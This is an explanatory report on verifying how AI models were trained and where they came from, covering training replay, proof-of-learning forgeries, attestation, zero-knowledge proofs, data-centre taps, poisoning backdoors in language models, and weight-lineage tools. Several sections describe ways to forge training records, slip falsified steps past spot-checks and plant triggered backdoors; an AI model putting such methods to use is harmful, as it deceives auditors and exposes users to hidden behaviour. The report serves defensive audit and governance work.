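Checking only some training steps leaves a serious gap. A developer could follow the stated procedure up to step 41,237, substitute slightly altered weights, and resume the procedure from step 41,239. Only step 41,238 would fail a replay. As with sampling chips, auditors who checked 1,000 of the 80,957 steps at random would have about a 1.2% chance of including it. A large substitution might show up as a sudden change between neighbouring checkpoints, but a small one could escape notice.

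Auditors could also lie by copying the published digests, as dishonest rebuilders of ordinary software could. To make this harder, auditors could exchange digests of intermediate results that Gensyn has not published.

Auditors also need to trust RepOps. Donaghy and colleagues say they provide the library, but they later call it proprietary and don't make clear whether auditors may read its source code. If auditors can only run a compiled copy, they depend on Gensyn for both the original result and the tool that checks it. If RepOps introduced the same fault into the original run and the check, the results would still match. An independent group could write a second version from the rules Gensyn describes, but it would need to know the exact order of every sum.

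Auditors can gain some independence from NVIDIA by replaying training on an ordinary processor. Such a replay does not use NVIDIA's closed compiler tools for its calculations, so it would fail if those tools had changed the result of Open-1B's training. It would be very slow, but even a few replays would be a useful check on the GPU software.

### Data collection and later training

The audit begins with the dataset Gensyn released. Most of that data came from existing public collections of web pages, and the rest from collections of computer code and scientific and mathematical text. Gensyn relied largely on filtering by the collections' creators and added a few simple rules. Replaying the training does not show whether those creators gathered and filtered the text as they said, or whether Gensyn copied it faithfully. Outsiders could check the copying by downloading the same collections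 and applying Gensyn's rules.

The audit also does not cover post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, because Open-1B was only pretrained. If another company trained it further and released it as a chatbot, Gensyn's digests would not verify that additional training. Exact replay would be harder for reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, because the model generates part of its own training data and auditors would have to reproduce those outputs too.

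For pretraining, a complete audit would rule out undisclosed data. If Gensyn had trained on extra documents to plant a backdoor, the affected steps would not match a replay using the published dataset. This is an advantage over a signed build record, which can omit an input. But Donaghy and colleagues go further and say that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Such certainty would require understanding the disclosed data, a much larger task than confirming that Gensyn used it.

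The dataset contains about 332 million documents, and training used 400 billion tokens. One person would need more than 2,000 years to read those tokens without a break, at 250 words a minute and about three-quarters of a word per token. Automated searches can find a phrase that somebody already suspects, and publishing the data lets people run such searches years later. If one of the public collections had included poisoned pages, every digest would still match, as in the example of the bank's fraud model.

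## Verifying a training run whose data and weights stay secret

The companies behind the most capable models publish neither their training data nor their weights, so outsiders can't replay a training step as they can with Open-1B. Such a company can still support a claim about how it trained a model in three ways, each of which starts with a commitment. It can show everything to an auditor who keeps it confidential, collect signed records from the machines that ran the training, or supply a mathematical proof that reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

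### Commitments

A commitment is a published digest of something the developer keeps secret. A developer that publishes the digest of its training data on 1 March can't later pass off a different dataset as the one it had then, because the digests wouldn't match. Readers can't work back from the digest to the data, but they could hash likely guesses and compare the results. A developer that commits to something short or predictable therefore has to mix in a secret random number before hashing.

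The developer can also arrange the digests of individual documents in a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use. This lets the developer show an auditor one document and prove that it belongs to the committed dataset without revealing the others.

A commitment to a dataset doesn't show that the developer trained on it, or that it includes all the training data. Suppose a developer commits to ten million documents, then trains on those and on 2,000 more that it never mentions. The published digest is accurate, and every document the auditor asks to see is in the committed dataset.

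Commitments are most useful when the developer makes them before training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains that a developer who commits this early can't invent a false history that leads to its final weights, because it doesn't know those weights yet. He adds that it isn't obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist at the start.

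| Method | Who sees the data and weights | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | The auditor | That the tests would expose a forged transcript |
| Signed records from attested hardware | Nobody outside the developer | The keys inside the hardware and the programs it measured |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody outside the developer | The proof software, and whatever links the proof to real machines |

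### Transcripts for a trusted auditor

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme for establishing who trained a model, for example after a theft. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which batches of data were used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the saved weights, allowing for rounding differences. To save computation, the verifier repeats only the largest updates, on the theory that a forged record would contain suspicious jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

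Attackers can exploit the tolerance. For example, a model might have a single weight that ends at 100, and the verifier might accept differences of up to 1. A thief who has only the final model could invent 200 checkpoints, 0.5 apart, and supply training data chosen so that it hardly changes the weight. When the verifier loads the checkpoint at 40 and trains on that data, it gets about 40 again. The next checkpoint is 40.5, which is within the tolerance, so the verifier accepts the forgery.

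Zhang and colleagues published an attack along these lines. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that a verifier could stop it by checking shorter intervals. But the group, which includes most of the original scheme's designers, also developed attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. A forger who knew how the verifier chose updates to check could steer the verifier towards updates that would pass. The group concluded that making the scheme provably secure would require a better theory of how training behaves.

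Forged transcripts also make claims about data unreliable. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if a developer can construct a second transcript that uses different batches but ends at the same model, the model appears both to have trained and not to have trained on the same examples.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a stricter scheme for establishing which data produced a model. The auditor receives the data, code and checkpoints. The developer must compute its random seed from the digests of all the training documents, and that seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would give a completely different order. A forger can't craft documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the weights at each point in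 training depend on documents the forger hasn't finished writing.

The auditor then tests whether the checkpoints match this order, using the tendency of models to remember recent training text especially well. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues calculate

memorisation = average error of *W* on unseen text − error of *W* on *d*

If the average error is 3.20 and the error on the document is 3.05, the score is 0.15. In experiments, the average score for a batch of documents peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. Testing 1% of the documents adds about 1.3% to the original run's computation.

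This test can't reveal additional documents, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. Choi and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model and secretly added data between two of its checkpoints, either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code. The weights changed unusually far between those checkpoints, and repeating the training confirmed the discrepancy. A smaller addition to a few intervals would escape notice. Their run had 18 intervals, so an auditor who repeated three at random would have a one-in-six chance of repeating the altered one.

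Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small direct changes to the weights or inserted backdoors, which may need little data. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. A developer might combine attacks, for example by removing as many documents as it adds so that the weights don't move unusually far. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues tested their defences only against single attacks. Srivastava and colleagues add that models may not always remember recent data in the way the test assumes.

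Many of these weaknesses come from the tolerance for rounding differences. Deterministic training removes the need for that tolerance, so any change in an interval the auditor reruns will show up, but the auditor still has to choose the right interval.

### Signed records for each stage

Signed records can identify the data and code that went into a model without disclosing either. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers use Sigstore to sign a record of each training run. The record would identify the dataset, training scripts and software environment, and include hashes of the settings and the type of processor. It would also contain the digest of the resulting model.

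An organisation that receives the model would check the record at a "promotion gate" before allowing the model into its systems. In one example, a team downloads a model that has no identified signer and comes in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what the supplier has to fix.

In this proposal, "attesting" means signing a statement, so a developer who signs a false record would pass the gate. Despite the paper's title, the proposal doesn't require remote attestation. Tan and colleagues haven't tested the gate yet. They say its assurances depend on how widely suppliers adopt signed records, and that it can't fully detect subtle backdoors.

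Attested hardware would make it harder for the developer to lie. Suppose a protected machine cleans the training data and signs a report containing a measurement of the cleaning program and the digest of its output, d4f0. A second machine reports that it loaded data with digest d4f0, ran a measured training program and produced weights with digest 77a2. An auditor could follow the digests from one stage to the next without seeing the data or weights. Someone would still have to review the measured programs, because a training program that downloaded undisclosed extra documents would also produce a valid report.

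The weak point is the attestation key. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts it from even one GPU, and a developer that trains on its own machines has the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail require. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies control the necessary chips, which makes the chips a poor basis for agreements between states that distrust each other's suppliers. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

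### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that otherwise look identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and may swap them. When he shows them again, Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

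A proof for a training run would show that a secret dataset and secret starting weights match their published digests, and that the stated procedure turns them into weights that match another published digest. It would do this without giving the auditor the data or the model.

Such proofs are slow to produce because the software must turn every multiplication and addition into equations it can check. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite another that takes about 250 seconds per step for a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a method that can also prove that a developer followed rules about which examples to use, but it too covers only fine-tuning.

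Most earlier systems also convert the model's numbers to a form of exact arithmetic before proving the calculation, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, which involved rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for proving a model's answer, but not for proving what happened during training.

Liang and colleagues verify a finished model's test score rather than its training history. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. For the operations their prototype covers, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof is useful evidence about the model's behaviour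 on the chosen text, but a model with a backdoor could get the same score.

### The June 2026 proposal

Researchers had largely dismissed proofs of whole training runs for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote Shavit's 2023 judgement that such techniques couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. They also cite *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) for an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that they say would add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

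Before training, the developer writes a detailed specification of the model and training procedure and publishes one digest covering the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor then picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one full training step on them as specified.

During training, the developer's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step and add each step's digest to a chain. Separate devices called network taps hash the traffic between servers. The auditor has already committed to a secret random number that determines which steps to check, so it can't change the selection later. It reveals the number only after signing the end of the chain, which keeps the developer from knowing in advance which steps it could safely falsify.

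Suppose the number selects layer 60 of step 41,207. The developer reloads the weights from that step, repeats the calculation on its GPUs and gives the intermediate values to the proof program. The program first checks that they match the digests from the original run. Then it recomputes a random selection of entries using the GPU's own rounding rules. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is

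0.99<sup>4605</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−20</sup>

The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the values.

This design takes much less work than earlier ones, mainly because it checks samples. Proving every operation in a single step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take roughly 100,000 times as much work as proving the sampled entries. The proposal therefore offers a weaker guarantee for far less work, rather than refuting the estimate by Baker and colleagues.

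If 1% of a run's steps were false, checking 1,000 random steps would miss them all about four times in 100,000. But if the developer falsified one step out of 100,000, the same audit would catch it about 1% of the time. Spot checks of Open-1B have the same weakness. Even if the auditor found the false step, the developer could blame a hardware fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and say that nobody can yet tell a single error from deliberate tampering.

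### Costs and exclusions

Nobody has built this system, so its costs are estimates. Most of the 2% to 10% overhead comes from making training deterministic, a cost that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on a much smaller model. The estimate includes about $326,000 for challenges during a $100 million run, with only ten steps proved in full. An auditor might need 500 to 1,000 random challenges against a developer who could cheat at any point in the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these would cost $7 million to $14 million, which could more than double the total overhead.

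They expect a working proof of concept within about 36 months if researchers in several fields make coordinated progress. The riskiest of the 13 open problems they list is proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradients. No one has done this for a complete language model using a GPU's normal arithmetic, and their first target is a model with just a million parameters. They say they would have to redesign the protocol if that fails.

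The design also leaves out much of how developers now train large models:

- **Mixture-of-experts models**, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, send each piece of text through only a few parts of the network. The specification can't list these choices in advance because they depend on the text.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a model on its own outputs, so the developer can't commit to that data beforehand.
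- **Training across several data centres** may use connections that different organisations control, whereas the design needs an auditor's tap on every link between servers.
- **Traffic between GPUs inside one server** doesn't pass through the taps. Baker and colleagues say that tapping connections between individual chips would be very difficult, partly because they carry terabytes a second.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these as extensions that wouldn't require a new design. They start with the simplest kind of pretraining because later stages build on it. Until someone builds the extensions, a successful proof would cover only the early training of a model that later went through reinforcement learning.

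### Runs that never happened and runs left out

The taps are essential because the developer produces all the other evidence. Suppose a regulator allows a company to train one model on a particular cluster in March, but the company trains a forbidden model there instead. It has already trained the permitted model on other machines, and during March it publishes digests from that earlier run as if they were new. The company can answer every challenge, because the proofs concern the committed numbers and don't show which machines produced them or when.

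A tap on that cluster would record the forbidden model's traffic, which wouldn't match the published run. The servers exchange data at every training step, so the auditor could also detect extra steps by comparing the number of exchanges with the number of declared steps.

Random checks of the committed data can expose large additions. If a developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks detect this with probability

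1 − α<sup>−*Q*</sup>

Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer who doubled the data, and 49 give the same chance of catching a 10% increase. By the same formula, catching a 0.1% increase would take about 4,600 checks. The method is therefore much better for checking limits on total computation than for finding a few poisoned documents.

The auditor must also be able to trust the tap. The stronger version of the proposal uses a device that the auditor owns and installs. It would have to hash at least 400 gigabits a second, and nobody has yet defined a standard way to match the traffic to the calculations. The weaker version uses signed firmware on the developer's network cards, but attacks like Lyakhov's on NVIDIA's BlueField 3 could undermine it. Neither version has a proven defence against a developer who secretly controls the tap.

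Even a perfect tap can't record a run on a cluster where nobody installed one. This matters more to a regulator than to a buyer. A buyer can compare the model it receives with the digest at the end of the verified run, and that check works even if the company trained other models elsewhere. A regulator may want to know that the company trained nothing else, which the proof can't establish.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, address part of this problem by placing taps where a data centre connects to the outside world. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves, and the operator keeps the original data. An auditor can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have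 a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters in the optical cables let the operator see every hash sent to the auditor and confirm that nothing else leaves with it. The device also prevents an operator from hiding messages in places such as packet timing and unused header fields.

Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the data centre through the tapped cables. They don't claim to prevent the run itself, and they assume that someone is guarding the building against hidden transmitters and other connections. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

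Their design doesn't cover computers that the operator hides. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could split a large run among several smaller data centres that each look harmless. To rule that out, an inspector would need to know where all the relevant chips are.

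## Verified history and hidden behaviour

In the earlier example of a bank's fraud model, every provenance record was accurate, but the model still had a backdoor because a contractor had poisoned its training data. Language model developers face the same risk from outsiders, because they train on public web pages that an attacker can alter beforehand.

### Poisoned public data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data, and that a small number can be enough. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

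Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used proportionally more text for larger models, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

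Gibberish is easy to notice, so Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the number of clean examples for Llama rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned Llama model did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one.

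These experiments don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. In their language-switching test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They describe earlier evidence on persistence as inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, but it tested backdoors inserted after pretraining. It is also uncertain whether the results hold for much larger models. Llama 3.1 405B has about 30 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments.

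Poisoned documents can be hard to find even when the training data is published. If 250 of Open-1B's 332 million training documents were poisoned, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 1% chance of seeing one.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Suppose a tester gives a model 10,000 ordinary prompts and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be

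(1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 ordinary prompts lead to harm. That is useful evidence about ordinary users, but almost no evidence about what happens when an attacker who knows the trigger types it.

Trying every possible trigger for a backdoor in a model is impractical, as is trying every number that might activate a hardware trojan. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and testing them at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years. Even a phrase that resembles the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the models mostly behaved normally when a prompt contained such a phrase.

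Testers who have a model's weights can examine its internal calculations as well as its answers, but they may still miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give some models a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. In certain cases this holds even for testers with full access to the weights and training data, but those cases involve specific training algorithms, so the result doesn't imply that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable.

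An outsider who can only poison data has less control than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this limits how well the attacker can hide the rule that decides which inputs activate the backdoor. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model the rule, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the rule whenever poisoning worked, and poisoning failed on rules that were too hard to reconstruct.

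The proof assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs that later activate the backdoor. More importantly, the defender needs some of those inputs, and someone who only suspects a backdoor has none. Kaneko therefore distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that one exists. His result should be most useful after an incident, when the operator's logs may contain a few triggers and the operator wants to block the rest.

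### From good answers to a trustworthy origin

Conversely, a buyer cannot conclude from a model's good test results that it is the model the seller named, according to a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the paper: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

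Different weights can give the same answers to any finite set of questions. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026), a paper on managing models when an organisation's policies change, reports a case in which tests could not distinguish models with materially different training histories. The paper doesn't claim that this is common, but one case is enough to show that passing the tests doesn't establish which training data produced a model.

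Help Net Security also describes an experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which put a backdoor into a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model was used as a coding assistant and its input contained the trigger, it disclosed a project's credentials. Ordinary coding tests would be unlikely to include that trigger, but comparing the file's digest with that of Alibaba's release would immediately show that somebody had changed the file.

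Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish a model's provenance before testing its behaviour. They recommend using the developer's signature to confirm that the file is the original and, if there is no signature, recording the model's integrity as an open risk. The advice is sensible, but a company that follows it will still know little about where an unsigned model came from.

### Comparing weights

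On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the model its own was derived from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) cite a study that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. Watermarks in a model's output are an unreliable substitute. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), common changes to the model, such as quantisation and fine-tuning, can make them undetectable.

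Lineage tests compare the weights themselves. Separate training runs normally end with unrelated weights, even if both developers used the same design, while fine-tuning often changes existing weights only slightly. One common measure of similarity between two lists of weights, *a* and *b*, is their cosine:

cosine = (*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

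Cosine similarity compares two lists of weights by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a toy model has the weights (3, −1, 2). A fine-tuned version with (3.1, −0.9, 2.1) scores 0.999 against it, while an unrelated model with (1, 5, 1) scores 0. Bin Adil and Aamir got similar results with real models. A quantised copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

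Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, free software released in 2026, starts by comparing two models' configuration files. If the comparison is inconclusive, the kit computes five scores from the weights.

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the lists of numbers that represent different tokens relate to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | How large those lists of numbers are |
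| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights of small layers that keep values within a steady range |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights in corresponding layers |

The kit combines these into a weighted average. It also compares the models' tokenizers but leaves the result out of the verdict because, as Cisco explains, many independently trained models use the same tokenizer.

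Cisco tested the toolkit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives the precision as 98.1% and the recall as 94.6%, which implies three missed relationships and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a four-layer one (training the smaller model to imitate the larger). That would explain the missed relationships, but not a match between unrelated models.

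These rates may be optimistic, because Cisco chose the weights in the average using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one that produced the rates. The kit's database covers about 150 base models, so at one false match per 56 unrelated pairs, comparing a model with all of them would produce two or three false matches. The true number should be lower, since Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs in the benchmark and the search skips models of very different sizes.

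The first stage creates a more serious problem because, according to the kit's documentation, a close enough match between configuration files produces the verdict "Confirmed Match" regardless of the score from the weights. Models that two developers trained separately from the same published design could therefore get that verdict. This conflicts with Cisco's own Model Provenance Constitution, a set of definitions for such tests, which states that a shared architecture does not make two models related. Buyers should look at the score from the weights as well as the verdict.

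Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the kit. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but two of its four authors work for Cisco and the other two for VAIL, a company with its own fingerprinting method. The researchers studied 37 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose documentation names the models they were built on. For each one, they used the kit's weight score to find the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184.

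Alibaba's Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue. They accounted for 20.9% of the close matches for Nemotron models built on Qwen, 11.9% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights and none for those built on Llama. VAIL's method, which compares behaviour, ranked the three groups in the same order. These results support the claim that the weights retain traces of their ancestry, but the study doesn't measure how often the kit judges a single pair correctly.

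Bin Adil and Aamir's separate tool, modelDNA, made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons and found the right parent for all 13 related models. By the same calculation as for the 10,000 prompts, no errors in 107 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%. They designed the tool to give no result when the evidence is weak, because a false accusation of copying would do more harm than a missed match.

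### Descendants, copies and safe models

A high similarity score doesn't show which model came first, because comparing A with B gives the same result as comparing B with A. *Witness Overlap* (2026) therefore treats finding related models and working out their order of descent as separate tasks. A low score doesn't rule out a relationship. Under Cisco's definitions, a distilled model is a descendant, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that comparing weights can't reveal distillation, because the new model inherits no weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents another test that separates fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from distilled models.

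Correctly finding that a file labelled "model X" descends from model X doesn't show that the file is an unaltered copy.

| File | Comparison of weights with model X | Digest compared with the published one | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's original | Match | Match | Whether the original has a backdoor |
| A quantised copy | Match | Mismatch | Whether quantisation weakened its safeguards |
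| A copy with an added backdoor | Probably a match | Mismatch | What the change does |
| A new model with the same design | No match | Mismatch | Its entire history |

The third file is the most dangerous for a buyer who relies on a lineage test. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe created a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Replacing that share of a model's weights with unrelated values of similar size would still leave a cosine similarity of about 0.9998 with the original. Bin Adil and Aamir measured the same similarity between Llama 2 and an ordinary fine-tuned version, which their tool mislabelled as a quantised copy.

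This calculation does not test either tool. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies such changes but does not report a matched evaluation of whether lineage tools miss them. It warns that attribution "is not a certificate of benign behavior", and the first row of the table shows why this is also true of a matching digest.

### Incidents, recalls and shared test results

Provenance is most useful after somebody has found a problem. Suppose a company discovers that its customer-service model reveals passwords when a message contains a certain phrase. If the fault is in the weights and their digest matches the developer's, the fault was introduced before release, and every other customer with that file has it too. If the digest differs, the company should first investigate what happened to its own copy.

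A developer with good training records can narrow the search further by testing the phrase on saved checkpoints. Open-1B has about 800 checkpoints, so halving the range each time would show where the behaviour first appeared in about ten tests. The developer could then search the data used just before that point. This works best if the model keeps the behaviour once it has learned it, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that models do not always do so.

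The developer also has to warn everyone who uses the model or something built on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no mechanism linking models to the applications that depend on them. Its researchers could trace the spread of vulnerable models only by combining several unconnected data sources. Digests would help them find exact copies, and lineage tests could identify fine-tuned and quantised descendants.

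Searching all of Hugging Face looks feasible. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes per model, and the site had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Checking them all would take 11 years on one computer, or about 40 days on 100. Even a false-match rate of one in a thousand could produce 2,900 false matches, so somebody would have to confirm the matches from other records. The search would also miss distilled models and any whose weights are secret.

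A descendant on the resulting list may not have inherited the fault. Chang and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors survived fine-tuning or passed to a distilled model, but the researchers in those studies had built the backdoors deliberately, and their results don't show that every fault persists. The list therefore identifies models to test or suspend.

Provenance also lets buyers share the cost of testing. If an independent laboratory publishes its results with the digest of the weights it tested, anyone whose file matches that digest can use the results. Such results are becoming easier to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA released a suite of risk tests in December, and that a public safety index now uses the two companies' list of risks.

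A company that quantises a model can't assume that its earlier score still applies. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. The score also may not apply if the chat template differs, even when the model file matches. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* notes that verifiable training mostly leaves out files such as chat templates. A laboratory should also publish digests of these files and the settings it used, so that buyers can check whether they are running the same system.

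## Suppliers and what the public record leaves out

Most buyers ask the supplier for documents and never image a chip or replay a training step. A bill of materials lists a product's parts: packages and versions for software, and components and their makers for hardware. For AI, it also lists models and datasets. In a declaration of conformity, the manufacturer states on its own responsibility that a product meets certain rules. A certificate is a similar statement from an outside body, usually about one version of the product. An audit, such as the one Ernst & Young did for Apple, examines how a company worked over a period.

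These documents describe a product or a company, not the particular item the buyer received. A hardware bill of materials can correctly name a chip and its factory even if somebody swapped that chip during shipping.

### An AI bill of materials

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials, issued jointly by CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of the other G7 countries in collaboration with the European Commission. The list has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the parallel duties in the EU's AI Act, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out.

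The table shows part of an entry from an invented supplier of software that checks invoices.

| Element | What the supplier declares | What the customer can check | What the customer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hash value | A digest beginning 6e1b | Whether the delivered file has that digest | Nothing further about the file's identity |
| Model description | Fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B | Whether a comparison of weights supports this | That nobody distilled another model into it |
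| Model training properties | One round of supervised fine-tuning | Very little | That no other training took place |
| Dataset hash | A digest beginning 90ac | Nothing without the dataset | That the supplier trained on this dataset |
| Dataset provenance | 40,000 invoices, labelled by a contractor | Whether the contractor confirms it | That the labels are honest |
| Infrastructure hardware | A link to a hardware bill of materials | Whether the part numbers match the server | The chips behind the part numbers |
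| Security compliance | A certificate | Whether the issuing body lists it | That it covers the current version |
| Author signature | The supplier's signature | Whether the signature is valid | That the statements above are true |

The guidance doesn't assign these checks to anyone. A customer with the model file can confirm the digest in seconds, but would need the supplier's cooperation to check nearly everything about the training. The bank whose fraud model was poisoned would have received an accurate entry, because a contractor did label the data.

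Customers who rely most heavily on their supplier may get the least information. If the supplier's product calls another company's model over the internet, the supplier has no file to hash and should enter "unknown" under the guidance.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with 17 partner organisations and published in July 2026, covers software in general. It does not cover checking an SBOM's accuracy and completeness, though it suggests that recipients use analysis tools to look for unlisted components. It also asks SBOM authors to say whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. If a supplier answers "unknown", a customer may later be able to disprove it.

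### What suppliers have to publish

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, will require manufacturers of most products with digital elements to draw up a software bill of materials, but not to publish it. Market surveillance authorities can obtain it on a reasoned request, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, an unofficial guide that quotes the Act.

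The legal minimum covers only top-level dependencies, but CISA also asks for dependencies of dependencies. The difference is large for AI software. For Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack, lists covering only the 48 projects and their direct dependencies would omit at least 6,796 packages, more than half the total.

Manufacturers can assess most products themselves under the Act. They can also assess "important, class I" products, which include boot managers and microprocessors with security functions, if they follow approved standards or certification schemes. Class II products always need an outside assessor. A CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, may therefore be based on an independent assessment or only on the manufacturer's own.

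Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, give technical documentation to the authorities on request, and give other information to companies that build on the model. Many open-source models are exempt from the last two requirements but not from the public summary. Under the Commission's template for the summary, large companies should name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by volume. The public can then see roughly where the text came from, but the list would not help anyone find 250 poisoned pages.

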